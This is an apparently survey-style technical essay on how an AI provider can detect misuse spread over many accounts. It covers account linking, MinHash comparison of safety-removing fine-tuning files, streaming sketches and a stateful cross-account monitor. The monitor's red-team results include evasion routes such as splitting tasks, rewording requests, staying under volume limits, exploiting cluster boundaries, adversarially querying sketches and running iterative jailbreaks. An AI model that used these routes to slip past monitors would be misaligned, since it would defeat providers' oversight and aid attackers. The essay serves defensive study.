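Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook deployed on its own site and on Instagram to find accounts that act alike at the same times. An actor has a limited number of machines and often a deadline, so the accounts tend to move together. In one early example, 450 accounts posting diet-pill spam kept switching among a few network addresses over a week. The method works as follows:

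1. Record each action as an account, a time and a "constraint", meaning something the attacker cannot vary freely, such as the network address or the page the accounts are promoting.
2. Count two accounts' actions as a match if they have the same constraint and fall within a set period of each other, such as an hour.
3. Over a week, work out how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Drop the pairs below a threshold, then group all accounts that a chain of similar pairs connects.
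5. Discard small groups. Facebook's security team set the limit at 200 accounts, because almost everyone in the groups above that size turned out to be malicious.

The measure in step 3 is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two accounts each send ten requests from one address and six of them match, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 10 − 6), about 0.43. SynchroTrap only compares accounts that share a constraint, and it adds up daily results instead of starting again each week. Even so, the weekly calculation took about 15 hours on 200 machines.

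In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts. In random samples from five applications, security specialists confirmed 99 to 100 percent of the accounts as malicious. In the three applications where Facebook already had other detectors, those detectors had missed at least three quarters of what SynchroTrap caught. These results cover only large groups, and nobody knows how many campaigns the system missed.

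Campaign A, with 40 accounts, would fall below the 200-account limit. Campaign B has enough accounts, but they may have no constraint in common. Spammers on Facebook can be linked by the page they all promote, but people asking a model for help have no such visible target, so the provider has to rely on network addresses and payment methods. I also expect lower precision on an API because many customers run programs on a schedule, which makes their activity less varied than that of people browsing a social network.

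Cao and colleagues also argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage even from an actor with unlimited accounts. They prove that the number of accounts that can act on one constraint undetected is below C(w, ⌊w/2⌋), the number of ways to choose half of w time windows. Their example uses one-hour windows over a week, so w is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to offer any practical protection.

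### Newer methods

*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes a system in use at a large payment platform. The system separates hard links, such as a shared bank account, phone number or identity document, from soft links, such as a shared device, browser cookie or network address. It first merges all accounts connected by hard links, which reduced 25 million accounts to 7.7 million units. It then adds up the soft links between those units, places strongly connected units near each other in a mathematical space, and looks for dense clusters.

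Hard links alone missed fraud rings that avoided sharing credentials, and treating all links equally grouped honest users with the rings. Liu reports that the combined method caught roughly twice as many known fraudulent accounts as hard links alone, with high precision, but the results section gives no exact figures for either. The largest merged unit contained 847 accounts. On an AI platform, a unit like that could belong to an attacker or a reseller, and merging accounts at the first step makes it difficult to separate the reseller's clients later.

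*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) presents a method that measures how far an overall outcome is distorted in each time interval, and looks at which accounts took part only once that evidence is fixed. This order stops an analyst from picking a group of accounts first and finding reasons to suspect it afterwards. According to the paper, other recent methods instead build networks from shared traces or combine several kinds of similar behaviour.

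The closest work to the problem here is by Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, who links accounts on a language-model API using only the times at which requests start and finish. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request. No more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one goes quiet another soon starts. Khilar measures this turn-taking with the ratio

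R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the number of requests account i has in progress, N is the total for the group and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. Independent accounts give an R of about 1. If the eight programs are busy 80 percent of the time, R falls to about 0.2.

Khilar planted simulated groups of accounts in real traffic from 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts on a public AI platform. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the timing-based method ranked the others with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for four common ways of dividing requests among accounts. One of the four was an honest company spreading its work over ten accounts. Because the method detects such a company as readily as an attacker, Khilar recommends starting from accounts that another detector has already flagged. If a search has no such starting point and honest shared set-ups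 outnumber campaigns ten to one, only about 9 percent of the groups found will be campaigns.

Hiding the pattern slowed Khilar's simulated attacker by about 40 percent when request limits were tight and it could run few programs at once, but hardly at all when limits were loose. Campaign B can avoid detection more easily by sending few requests. Its accounts send ten a day, while Khilar's tests on the public platform covered accounts with at least ten an hour.

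### Comparing training files

The provider can find training files that partly overlap by computing the Jaccard similarity of their sets of examples. Two files of 300 examples each that share 200 have a similarity of 200/400, or 0.5. If they share 100, the similarity is 100/500, or 0.2.

Checking every pair of the hypothetical provider's 10,000 monthly jobs would take about 50 million comparisons, and checking a year's jobs would take about 7.2 billion. MinHash, a technique developed in the 1990s to find near-duplicate web pages, speeds up each comparison by reducing every file to a short signature. Banding then avoids most of the comparisons.

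MinHash uses hash functions, which turn a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The provider applies one hash function to every example in a file and keeps only the smallest number. Each distinct example across two files is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the numbers kept for the two files match if and only if that example is in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity, which is the share of distinct examples that appear in both files.

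Repeating this with 128 different hash functions gives a signature of 128 numbers, which takes up about a kilobyte regardless of file size. The share of positions where two signatures match is an estimate of the files' similarity. If the true similarity is 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04.

For banding, the provider cuts each signature into 32 bands of four numbers and sorts files by the contents of each band. Two files become a candidate pair if all four numbers agree in at least one band. With a similarity of s, a given band agrees with probability s⁴, so the chance of becoming a candidate pair is

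P = 1 − (1 − s⁴)³²

At s = 0.5, each band has a 6.25 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that none of the 32 bands agree is 0.9375³², or about 13 percent, so the provider has about an 87 percent chance of noticing the pair.

| Similarity of the two files | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.6 | 99% |

The provider then compares the full signatures of the candidate pairs, discards the weak matches, and has someone review the examples that the remaining files share. Using more numbers per band would produce fewer false candidates but miss more moderate overlaps.

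### Finding campaign A

Suppose any two of campaign A's files have a similarity of 0.5. Each of the two files that the detector accepted would then form a candidate pair with about 33 of the 38 rejected ones. The two accepted files matter most because they produced working models, and the provider can find them through their pairings with rejected files. If the similarity is only 0.2, each accepted file would pair with about two rejected ones on average and would have roughly a 14 percent chance of pairing with none.

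Honest customers' files overlap too, because many people train on the same public datasets. If 500 customers built half-overlapping files around one popular dataset, those files would produce about 109,000 candidate pairs, compared with about 680 from campaign A's 40 files. The provider should therefore keep hashes of well-known public examples and remove those examples before calculating signatures.

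Removing public data can also uncover a match. Two files of 10,000 examples that share only 100 have a similarity of about 0.005, and banding will almost never pair them. But if the other 9,900 examples in each file come from public datasets, removing them leaves two identical sets of 100. However, if an actor weakened a model's refusals using only popular harmless datasets, removing public data would leave no distinctive examples to match.

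Templates can similarly make unrelated customers' files look alike. A provider may prefer to hash short runs of words instead of whole examples, because a small edit then changes only a few of the hashes. But if a tutorial or data-preparation tool puts the same instructions at the top of every example, unrelated files will share those hashes. The provider can reduce these false matches by ignoring text that appears in many unrelated accounts' files, or by giving rare text more weight.

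Reworded copies are harder to detect. Changing one word completely changes the hash of a whole example, and a thorough rewrite leaves few runs of words in common even if the examples train the model to do the same thing. Finding those files requires comparing their meaning. MinHash is still worth running because it takes little compute and an actor who rewrites everything has to do extra work for every file.

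### Splitting and merging

A provider can mistakenly split one actor's accounts into several groups or merge unrelated actors' accounts into one. Splitting mostly causes missed detections. If the provider splits campaign B into ten groups of 50 accounts, every group falls below SynchroTrap's minimum of 200, and each sends only 500 of the provider's 100 million daily requests.

Merging unrelated accounts harms honest customers. Suppose the provider merges campaign A's 40 accounts with 960 students behind the same university address, each of whom has submitted one file. Banning the group would ban 24 students for every campaign account. Merging also weakens the evidence. If the detector wrongly rejects 1 percent of the students' files, the rejection rate falls from 95 percent for the campaign alone to about 5 percent for the merged group.

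Wrongly merging accounts becomes a much bigger problem when links form chains. Suppose the provider compares every pair among all 1 million accounts and wrongly links two in every million pairs. There are about 500 billion pairs, so this creates about a million false links, or two per account on average. If those links fall at random, they will connect about 80 percent of all accounts into a single group. SynchroTrap reduces this risk by comparing only accounts with a constraint in common, but any method that groups accounts by chains needs an extremely low false link rate. Requiring several separate links before joining two large groups also helps.

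A provider can avoid much of the damage by storing each link as a probability and forming groups only when it needs them. For each signal, it estimates a likelihood ratio: how many times more common the signal is among pairs with the same actor than among pairs of strangers. It then multiplies the starting odds by the ratios:

odds after the evidence = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

Say the odds that two fine-tuning jobs share an actor start at 1 to 10,000. A common network address with a ratio of 50 raises them to 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5 percent, which is far too low to join the accounts. If the files also share distinctive examples, with a ratio of 4,000, the odds become 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. (All these values are invented. A real provider would estimate them from pairs that its investigators had already checked.)

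Multiplying the likelihood ratios is only valid if the signals are independent. Accounts that use the same proxy may share an IP address, a sign-up location and similar activity times, so treating these as three separate signals would count the shared proxy three times. Signals that usually occur together need a single joint ratio.

Each stored link should include its probability, the signals behind it and the dates when it held. Without dates, a company whose stolen API key was misused for three weeks would stay under suspicion indefinitely. The record should also distinguish "same actor" from "same supplier", since unrelated actors may buy access from the same proxy service.

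If the provider stores the probability that each account belongs to a group, it can weight the account's score by that probability. A student's account with a 2 percent probability then adds almost nothing to the group's total, and the provider can revise the probability if new evidence arrives.

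## Counting repeated patterns with small memory

Linking works only if accounts have something in common, and campaign B's 500 accounts may share no card, device or network address. But an actor who runs them with a program will probably send similar text from many of them. A provider can look for this repetition without knowing who owns any account. The provider reduces each request to a pattern, such as a code for the wording that stays the same when names and numbers change, and counts how often each pattern arrives.

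The obvious way to count patterns is to keep a table with one entry for each. Suppose the invented provider's 100 million daily requests contain 10 million different patterns. At 16 bytes per entry, the table takes 160 MB. If nearly every request had its own pattern, it would take 1.6 GB, which fits on one server, so a provider of this size could start with exact daily counts. Memory becomes a problem when the provider wants separate tables for several kinds of pattern, every hour and every data centre. It can then use sketches, which are small tables of fixed size that estimate the counts.

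Companies have long used such methods on other data. *Finding the Frequent Items in Streams of Data* (Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou, 2009) mentions that AT&T applied them to internet traffic and Google to search queries. As of December 2026, no AI provider appears to have publicly said that it uses sketches to find misuse. Khilar notes that providers run content classifiers, behavioural fingerprints and coordination detectors but do not publish their methods. Using sketches for this purpose is therefore a proposal, and the evidence for it comes from other fields.

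### The count-min sketch

*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the count-min sketch, a table of counters with d rows and w columns, all starting at zero. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every pattern to one of the row's w counters. When a request arrives, the provider adds 1 to the pattern's counter in each row. To estimate how often a pattern has appeared, the provider takes the smallest of that pattern's d counters.

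Different patterns sometimes share a counter, which then holds their combined count. A counter can therefore be too high but never too low, so the smallest of a pattern's counters is closest to the true count and serves as the estimate. Suppose a pattern has appeared 5,000 times and its counters in three rows are 5,040, 5,012 and 61,300. Some popular pattern shares the third counter, but the estimate is still 5,012.

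The provider chooses the size of the table from two numbers. It sets ε, the largest error it will accept as a share of all requests, and δ, the chance that an estimate has a larger error than that. Then

w = ⌈e/ε⌉ and d = ⌈ln(1/δ)⌉

where e is about 2.718, ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding up. If N is the total number of requests, an estimate exceeds the true count by more than εN with probability at most δ.

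The proof is short:

1. Take one pattern and one row. The counter holds the pattern's true count plus X, the combined count of all other patterns that landed there.
2. Each other pattern lands there with probability of at most 1/w, so X averages at most N/w, which is no more than εN/e.
3. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1/e chance of reaching e times its average. The chance that X exceeds εN is therefore at most 1/e.
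4. The estimate is off by more than εN only if this happens in every row. The provider picks each row's hash function independently, so the chance is at most (1/e)^d, which is no more than δ.

For the invented provider, let ε be 0.000001 and δ be 0.001. The table then has 7 rows of 2,718,282 counters. At four bytes each, these roughly 19 million counters take about 76 MB, however many different patterns arrive. After 100 million requests, an estimate has at least a 99.9 percent chance of being too high by at most 100.

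If campaign B uses one pattern for its 5,000 daily requests, the sketch will almost certainly estimate the count at between 5,000 and 5,100. A per-account limit would not detect the campaign because no account sends more than 10 requests, but the combined count is 50 times the sketch's largest likely error.

A campaign of 60 requests a day does not stand out. Its estimated count could be anywhere from 60 to 160, and a pattern that appeared only once could have an estimate of 101. A table ten times as large, about 760 MB, would reduce the error to 10. But even an exact count of 60 would not be suspicious, because many harmless patterns appear that often.

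The 99.9 percent applies to each estimate separately. If the provider looked up all 10 million patterns, as many as 10,000 estimates could be off by more than 100. Errors large enough to cause false alarms are far rarer. For a pattern that appeared once to reach an estimate of 1,000, other patterns would have to add at least 999 to its counter in all seven rows. They add about 37 on average, so by the same argument as in the proof, the chance is at most (37/999)^7, or about one in ten billion.

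### Finding the most common patterns

A heavy hitter is an item that makes up more than a chosen share of a stream. If the share is 0.001 percent, a pattern at the invented provider becomes a heavy hitter once it exceeds 1,000 requests a day, and at most 100,000 patterns can qualify.

A count-min sketch stores only counters, so it cannot list its heavy hitters. Cormode and Muthukrishnan solve this by keeping a separate list of candidates. Each time a pattern arrives, the provider updates the sketch, looks up the pattern's new estimated count and adds the pattern to the list if that estimate has passed the threshold. The sketch never underestimates a count, so the list cannot miss a heavy hitter.

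Two simpler approaches store only some of the patterns, each with its own counter. One is Misra-Gries, published in 1982, which stores at most k − 1 patterns. If a new request's pattern already has a counter, the method adds 1 to it. If not, the pattern takes a free counter. If none is free, the method subtracts 1 from every counter, discards the new pattern and frees any counter that has reached zero.

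Each round of subtraction cancels k requests: the new one and one from each of the k − 1 counters. There can be at most N/k rounds, so every pattern with more than N/k requests still has a counter at the end, and its count is too low by at most N/k.

Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi propose Space-Saving in *Efficient Computation of Frequent and Top-k Elements in Data Streams*. This method replaces patterns instead of subtracting from their counts. When a new pattern arrives and all m counters are taken, the method replaces the pattern with the smallest count and adds 1 to its count. With two counters and the stream X, Y, Y, Z, the counts after three arrivals are 1 for X and 2 for Y. Z then replaces X and gets a count of 2, along with a note that 1 of the 2 may be an overcount. Each request adds 1 to one counter, so after N requests the counters add up to N and the smallest is at most N/m.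 No count can be too high by more than N/m, and any pattern with more than N/m requests is guaranteed a counter.

| | Misra-Gries | Space-Saving | Count-min sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters for an error of 100 in 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 19 million |
| Direction of error | Too low | Too high | Too high |
| Certainty of the error limit | Always holds | Always holds | 99.9% for each estimate |
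| Patterns it can estimate | Those on its list | Those on its list | Any pattern |
| Can remove past requests | No | No | Yes |

Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou compared these methods on 10 million packets of web traffic, a day's worth from a major network. Space-Saving found every frequent item with no false positives. Misra-Gries also found them all but, at the settings they used, reported a very large number of infrequent items too. The fastest sketch was 5 to 10 times slower than the fastest counter-based method. Even the smallest sketch used three times as much memory as the largest counter-based method, partly because the sketches had extra layers that let them list frequent items.

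All the methods in that comparison should be fast enough for an AI provider. They handled hundreds or thousands of items per millisecond on the hardware of the time, and the invented provider receives about 1,200 requests a second. Space-Saving is the better choice for a daily list of the most common patterns. A count-min sketch is more useful for investigation, because an analyst who finds a suspicious pattern today can look up its count on any earlier day, even if it was too rare to make that day's list. Running both would use perhaps 100 MB a day for the invented provider.

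### Counting accounts instead of requests

For campaigns spread over many accounts, the number of different accounts that send a pattern is often more useful than the total number of requests. One company's overnight job may send the same pattern 2 million times from one account, while a safety-removal campaign sends its pattern 5,000 times from 500 accounts. Ranking patterns by requests puts the company far above the campaign, and ranking them by accounts reverses the order.

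HyperLogLog can estimate the number of different accounts, which a count-min sketch cannot do because it keeps no record of which accounts it has already counted. HyperLogLog turns each account's identifier into a random-looking string of binary digits. About one string in 512 starts with nine zeros, so if the longest run of zeros at the start of any string is nine, the method has probably processed several hundred different accounts. An account that sends 10 requests produces the same string each time, so its repeat requests don't change the estimate. One run of zeros gives only a crude estimate, so HyperLogLog sorts the strings into m groups, records the longest run in each and combines the results.

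*HyperLogLog* (Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, 2007) shows that the typical error is about 1.04/√m, where m is the number of groups. The method can estimate counts well beyond a billion to within about 2 percent, using 1.5 kilobytes of memory. With 256 groups, the typical error is 6.5 percent, so an estimate for campaign B would usually fall within about 33 of the true count of 500. At one byte per group, tracking 100,000 patterns takes about 26 MB.

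The provider might start a HyperLogLog counter for a pattern only after that pattern passes 1,000 requests. Campaign B's remaining 4,000 requests would still include nearly all its accounts. But a pattern that 500 accounts each used once would never reach the threshold, even though such a pattern is worth noticing.

Network security has a close equivalent in the problem of finding superspreaders, which are computers that contact many different destinations in a short time, often to try to infect them. In *New Streaming Algorithms for Fast Detection of Superspreaders*, Venkataraman, Song and colleagues (2005) point out that superspreaders can generate little traffic. Some in their data produced less than 0.004 percent of the total. They define the general problem as finding every x that appears with many different y's in a stream of (x, y) pairs. At an AI provider, x would be the pattern and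 y the account.

Their simpler method hashes each pair to a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the pair only if the number is below a cut-off. A repeated pair gets the same number each time, so repetition doesn't make it more likely to be kept, and the method stores each kept pair only once. In their example, the method should report sources with at least 1,000 destinations but not those with fewer than 500, with at most a 5 percent chance of error for any source. Keeping 5.2 percent of pairs is enough. On average, a source with 1,000 destinations has 52 pairs in the sample and one with 500 has 26, so the method reports any source with more than 39 sampled pairs.

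Halving those limits to suit campaign B doubles the share of pairs kept to 10.4 percent. The provider would report patterns that reach about 500 accounts and ignore nearly all those with fewer than 250. It would store at most 10.4 million pairs a day, or about 166 MB at 16 bytes each. To find patterns with only 50 accounts at the same accuracy, the provider would have to keep every pair, so sampling would save no memory.

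Venkataraman and colleagues also describe a two-stage version that uses less memory when most sources have few destinations. The first stage samples pairs at a low rate, 0.6 percent in the same example, and the second stage examines only sources already sampled in the first. This should suit an AI provider because most patterns probably come from only one account each.

A system called EarlyBird detected computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, by looking for identical content that many machines were sending to many others. Singh, Estan and colleagues (2004) report in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* that over months of use at the University of California, San Diego, it detected every worm and virus known to be active on the network, as well as several that nobody had yet identified.

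That is encouraging, but worms are easier to find than safety-removal attempts. Copies of a worm contain long stretches of identical code that uninfected computers are unlikely to send, while a person can ask a model for the same thing in many ways. Legitimate requests can also spread as quickly as worms. If a popular tutorial includes an example prompt, thousands of unrelated accounts may send it within days. A large company can also have hundreds of accounts, although the provider can count them as one customer if it has already linked them.

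### Choosing what to count

A counter treats two requests as the same only if they have the same pattern, so the choice of pattern matters more than the choice of algorithm. If patterns are too specific, one campaign breaks up into thousands of small counts. If they are too general, the campaign shares its count with honest customers. A provider has several options:

- **Template hashes.** A template is the fixed part of a prompt, after removing details such as names, dates and numbers. Its hash works well for requests that come from a program, like the distillation prompts that Anthropic found in tens of thousands of variations, but rewording the template defeats it.
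- **Fingerprints of training data.** A provider can count how many accounts have uploaded the same training example, or files with the same MinHash band. Even if each of the invented provider's 10,000 monthly jobs had 1,000 examples, the total would be only 10 million, so it can count these exactly.
- **Cluster labels.** If the provider groups requests by meaning, it can count each group's label, which makes rewording less effective.
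- **Refusal types.** An actor may try direct requests before splitting up the task, as the operator in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* did, so a sudden rise in new accounts receiving the same type of refusal may be an early sign of a campaign. It may also follow a news event, or an update that makes the model refuse more often.

Popular harmless patterns will top the list whatever the provider counts. Many natural data sets roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If the invented provider's 10 million patterns followed it, the most common would appear about 6 million times a day. Campaign B, with 5,000 requests, would rank about 1,200th. A campaign of 60 requests would rank about 100,000th, and nobody could review a list that long every day.

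Removing known harmless patterns shortens the list. Venkataraman and colleagues similarly suggest identifying busy web servers early and keeping them on a separate list. The provider should regularly review its list of harmless patterns, because an actor could start using a template after the provider has approved it.

Weighting requests by harm helps more. A count-min sketch can add any positive number to its counters, and Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou note that Space-Saving also extends to weighted counts. For each request, the provider can add a classifier's harm score between 0 and 1 instead of adding 1. Suppose the average score is 0.002 across all requests and 0.2 for campaign B, which is still far too low to block any one request. Campaign B then accounts for 1,000 of the day's 200,000 points, so its share rises from 0.005 percent of requests to 0.5 percent of points.

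A very common template can still rank above the campaign. If the top template's 6 million requests average 0.001, they add up to 6,000 points. The provider can also keep an unweighted sketch and divide the weighted estimate by the unweighted one to get each pattern's average score, which is 0.001 for the template and 0.2 for the campaign. It can then rank only the patterns whose average is high enough.

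Weighting also makes the sketch more accurate, because the error limit is a share of the total weight. With ε at 0.000001 and a total of 200,000 points, the limit is 0.2 points. If the campaign's 60 requests also averaged 0.2 points per request, they would add 12 points, well above the limit. A class of 60 security students working on the same exercise could produce the same total, so the total alone would not show that the requests were malicious.

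Weighting helps only if the classifier scores the campaign's requests higher than ordinary ones. If the parts of campaign B's task average 0.002, as ordinary requests do, weighting won't help the provider detect it. Counts of distinct accounts don't depend on the classifier, so it makes sense to keep them alongside the weighted counts.

### Windows and decay

A count needs a time limit, or old activity would eventually obscure anything new. Starting a new sketch every day is simplest, but a campaign active around midnight then has its count split between two days. Hourly sketches avoid this because the provider can combine any 24 consecutive hours. Adding two count-min sketches counter by counter gives exactly the sketch of both periods together, provided they have the same size and hash functions. Sketches from different data centres can be combined in the same way.

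HyperLogLog records combine by taking the larger value in each group, and an account that appears in both periods still counts only once. Long windows can therefore expose an actor who keeps discarding accounts. Suppose a small campaign sends 60 requests a day from six accounts and replaces all six every morning. After 30 days, it has used 180 accounts, while an honest team of six still has six. (A new product that gains six customers a day would look similar, so the provider would also want to check whether the earlier accounts have gone quiet.)

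Adding up requests over a longer window helps less. In a week, campaign B sends 35,000 requests, but the sketch's error limit also rises sevenfold, to 700, and the counts for harmless patterns grow at the same rate.

Another option is decay, which gradually reduces the weight of old requests. Each day, the provider multiplies every counter by a fixed number λ below 1 before adding the new requests:

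new total = λ × old total + today's count

If λ is about 0.906, a request loses half its weight in a week. Campaign B's total would level off at about 53,000 if it continued at 5,000 a day, then halve every week after it stopped. Decay needs one sketch instead of one for each past day, but an analyst can no longer look up what happened on a particular date.

A provider can also look past the popular templates by searching for sudden changes. *What's new* (2005), also by Cormode and Muthukrishnan, introduces the "deltoid", an item whose count differs greatly between two periods or two places. The difference can be measured in absolute terms, in relative terms or by how much the count varies. If a template with 6 million requests varies by 1 percent, it changes by 60,000, which is 12 times campaign B's whole volume. Campaign B therefore stands out more in relative terms, because it has gone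 from nothing to 5,000. To check a particular pattern, the provider can look it up in both days' sketches and subtract, and the result will usually be within 100 of the true change. The launch of a new app produces the same kind of jump, so a large relative change is a reason to look at a pattern's content and accounts before drawing any conclusion.

### Keeping the counts reliable

The count-min guarantee assumes that requests are chosen independently of the hash functions. Someone who knows the functions can choose requests that make the estimates badly wrong. *Compact Frequency Estimators in Adversarial Environments* (Markelon, Filić and Shrimpton, 2023) reports that the widely used RedisBloom library had fixed, public hash functions. In a count-min sketch, such manipulation can only raise estimates, so it could overwhelm analysts with false alarms or cast suspicion on an honest customer's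 template, but it could not hide a campaign by lowering its count.

The basic remedy is to choose the hash functions with a secret key. Clayton, Patton and Shrimpton (2019) show in *Probabilistic Data Structures in Adversarial Environments* that simple additions of this kind give provable protection with little overhead. Markelon and colleagues found, however, that an attacker with enough resources could still cause large errors by repeatedly querying the sketch, even when the key and counters were secret. This attack must happen online, which makes it easier to detect and slow down. An AI provider has no reason to show customers the estimates, and withholding them removes the most direct way to learn about the hash functions. Markelon and colleagues also propose replacing count-min with Count-Keeper, which can flag suspicious estimates and was typically at least twice as accurate on non-adversarial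 data.

Changing the key regularly limits the damage if it leaks, but sketches made with different keys cannot be added together. A provider that wants 30-day totals could use each key for 60 days and start the next one 30 days before the old one expires, running two sketches during the overlap. The provider should recount the pattern exactly from whatever request logs it still has before banning anyone because of a high count.

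## Grouping requests by meaning across accounts

Sketches count repeated wording, so an actor who rewords every request can stay off the list of common patterns. A provider can use embeddings to look for repeated meaning instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a trained model produces from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a program can compare the embeddings of two requests to estimate how closely they are related.

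The usual comparison multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If each list is first scaled so that its squares sum to 1, identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Two questions about resetting a router might score 0.9 even if they share few words.

A provider can use embeddings to run a stateful monitor, which judges each request together with earlier ones. The earlier requests can come from other accounts.

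### The online stateful monitor

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such a monitor to catch cyberattacks that an actor divides among accounts. It works on live traffic and handles each request as follows:

1. **Score the request.** A small language model reads the request and the conversation so far, then gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Many providers already run an ordinary monitor of this kind.
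2. **Embed it.** An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers.
3. **Find its cluster.** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, which is roughly the average of the embeddings in it. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly. If not, the request starts a new cluster.
4. **Keep the suspicious entries.** Each cluster stores its most suspicious conversations, ranked by score and without duplicates.
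5. **Review if there is enough evidence.** A language model reads the new request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it. Without enough evidence, the request goes through with no review.

A new request can trigger a review if its own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal. A cluster with many moderate scores can also trigger one, but only if its k highest scores add up to more than a threshold and k earlier entries are each above a minimum.

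In an invented example, k is 5, the threshold is 2 and the minimum is 0.3. Five conversations from five accounts score 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36, which add up to 2.01, so the next request in that cluster goes to review. An ordinary monitor that refuses requests at 0.8 would have let all five through.

Using only the highest scores makes large harmless clusters less likely to trigger reviews than adding up every score, which could flag a popular template just because many people use it. Large clusters can still trigger reviews by mistake, however. If one harmless request in 10,000 wrongly scores above 0.4, a cluster of 100,000 will contain about ten such requests, which is enough to start a review. A provider with heavy traffic would therefore need to let old entries expire or set higher thresholds for larger clusters.

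The reviewing model is instructed to treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as strong evidence and repetition within one session as weaker evidence, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions. The entries include session identifiers but don't show who is behind each session, so one developer with five windows open could look like five people. A provider should therefore also tell the reviewer which accounts it has already linked.

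Comparing requests with cluster centres makes the method fast enough for live use. If the invented provider had 100,000 clusters, each new request would need 100,000 comparisons, rather than the 100 million needed to compare it with every request from the past day. Rebuilding all the clusters each time a request arrived would be slower still, because the time required grows with the square of the number of requests. Brown and colleagues also found that the monitor's memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

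### Results on simulated traffic

The researchers tested the monitor on 50 attack tasks based on security exercises, which their test policy forbade. They hid the attacks among benign conversations from coding and web-browsing agents, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, and repeated the tests five times with new benign samples. The ordinary and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini to judge requests.

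Recall here is the share of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which it refused anything.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Refusals per million benign conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 23,500–30,900 |
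| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% | 90,100 |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% | 43,000 |

At a false positive rate of 1.47 percent, the stateful monitor caught about 11 more campaigns in every hundred than the ordinary one. When both were set to catch 85 percent of campaigns, the stateful monitor refused fewer than half as many benign conversations. These are real improvements, but at a 1.47 percent false positive rate, either monitor would still interrupt many benign conversations. If the hypothetical provider's 100 million daily requests came in conversations of ten, that would be 147,000 interruptions a day.

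The refusal rate for honest security specialists would probably be higher than these averages, because most of the benign test traffic was ordinary programming and web tasks. It included few matched benign requests, which look most like parts of an attack. According to the reviewer's instructions, the test policy can block legitimate defensive work.

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as the volume of benign traffic grows very large. The table does not show by how much, because the tests with 10 and 100 benign conversations used different false positive rates. One likely cause is that larger clusters collect more harmless requests with mistakenly high scores. Campaign B makes up one in 20,000 requests at the invented provider, so it is roughly 200 times more diluted than the harmful traffic in the harder test. The published results do not show whether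 the monitor would still be useful at that dilution.

The stateful monitor also caught attacks earlier. By the paper's measure, with 100 benign conversations per harmful one, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 under an ordinary monitor. However, the measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from the stateful monitor catching more campaigns in this comparison (85 percent, compared with 68.3 percent). An attacker may also get much of what they wanted within 25 steps.

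About 99 percent of traffic had negligible added delay because it needed only a score, an embedding and a search through the cluster centres. The slower language-model review mainly affected the remaining 1 percent.

### Two months of adversarial testing

Six testers, including some of the paper's authors, spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which real customers normally couldn't see.

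The testers found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, leaving each cluster with too little evidence for a review. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to match each request to a set of related clusters instead of one centre. The testers also found that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the entries by suspicion and shows the reviewer only the top few.

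The monitor caught 82 percent of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. The testers worked against several versions of the monitor, so these figures do not measure the performance of the final version.

The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to get around refusals, although it was not built to do so. People who make such attempts often reuse variations of the same request in new sessions, even after changing accounts. The monitor flagged more of these requests as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

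Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt and tested the monitor in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. It reduced the success rates of two standard iterative jailbreaking methods from 77 to 0 percent and from 80 to 9 percent, but methods adapted to the monitor still worked. Their version refused 3.5 percent of benign requests, ten times as many as the same classifier refused without clustering.

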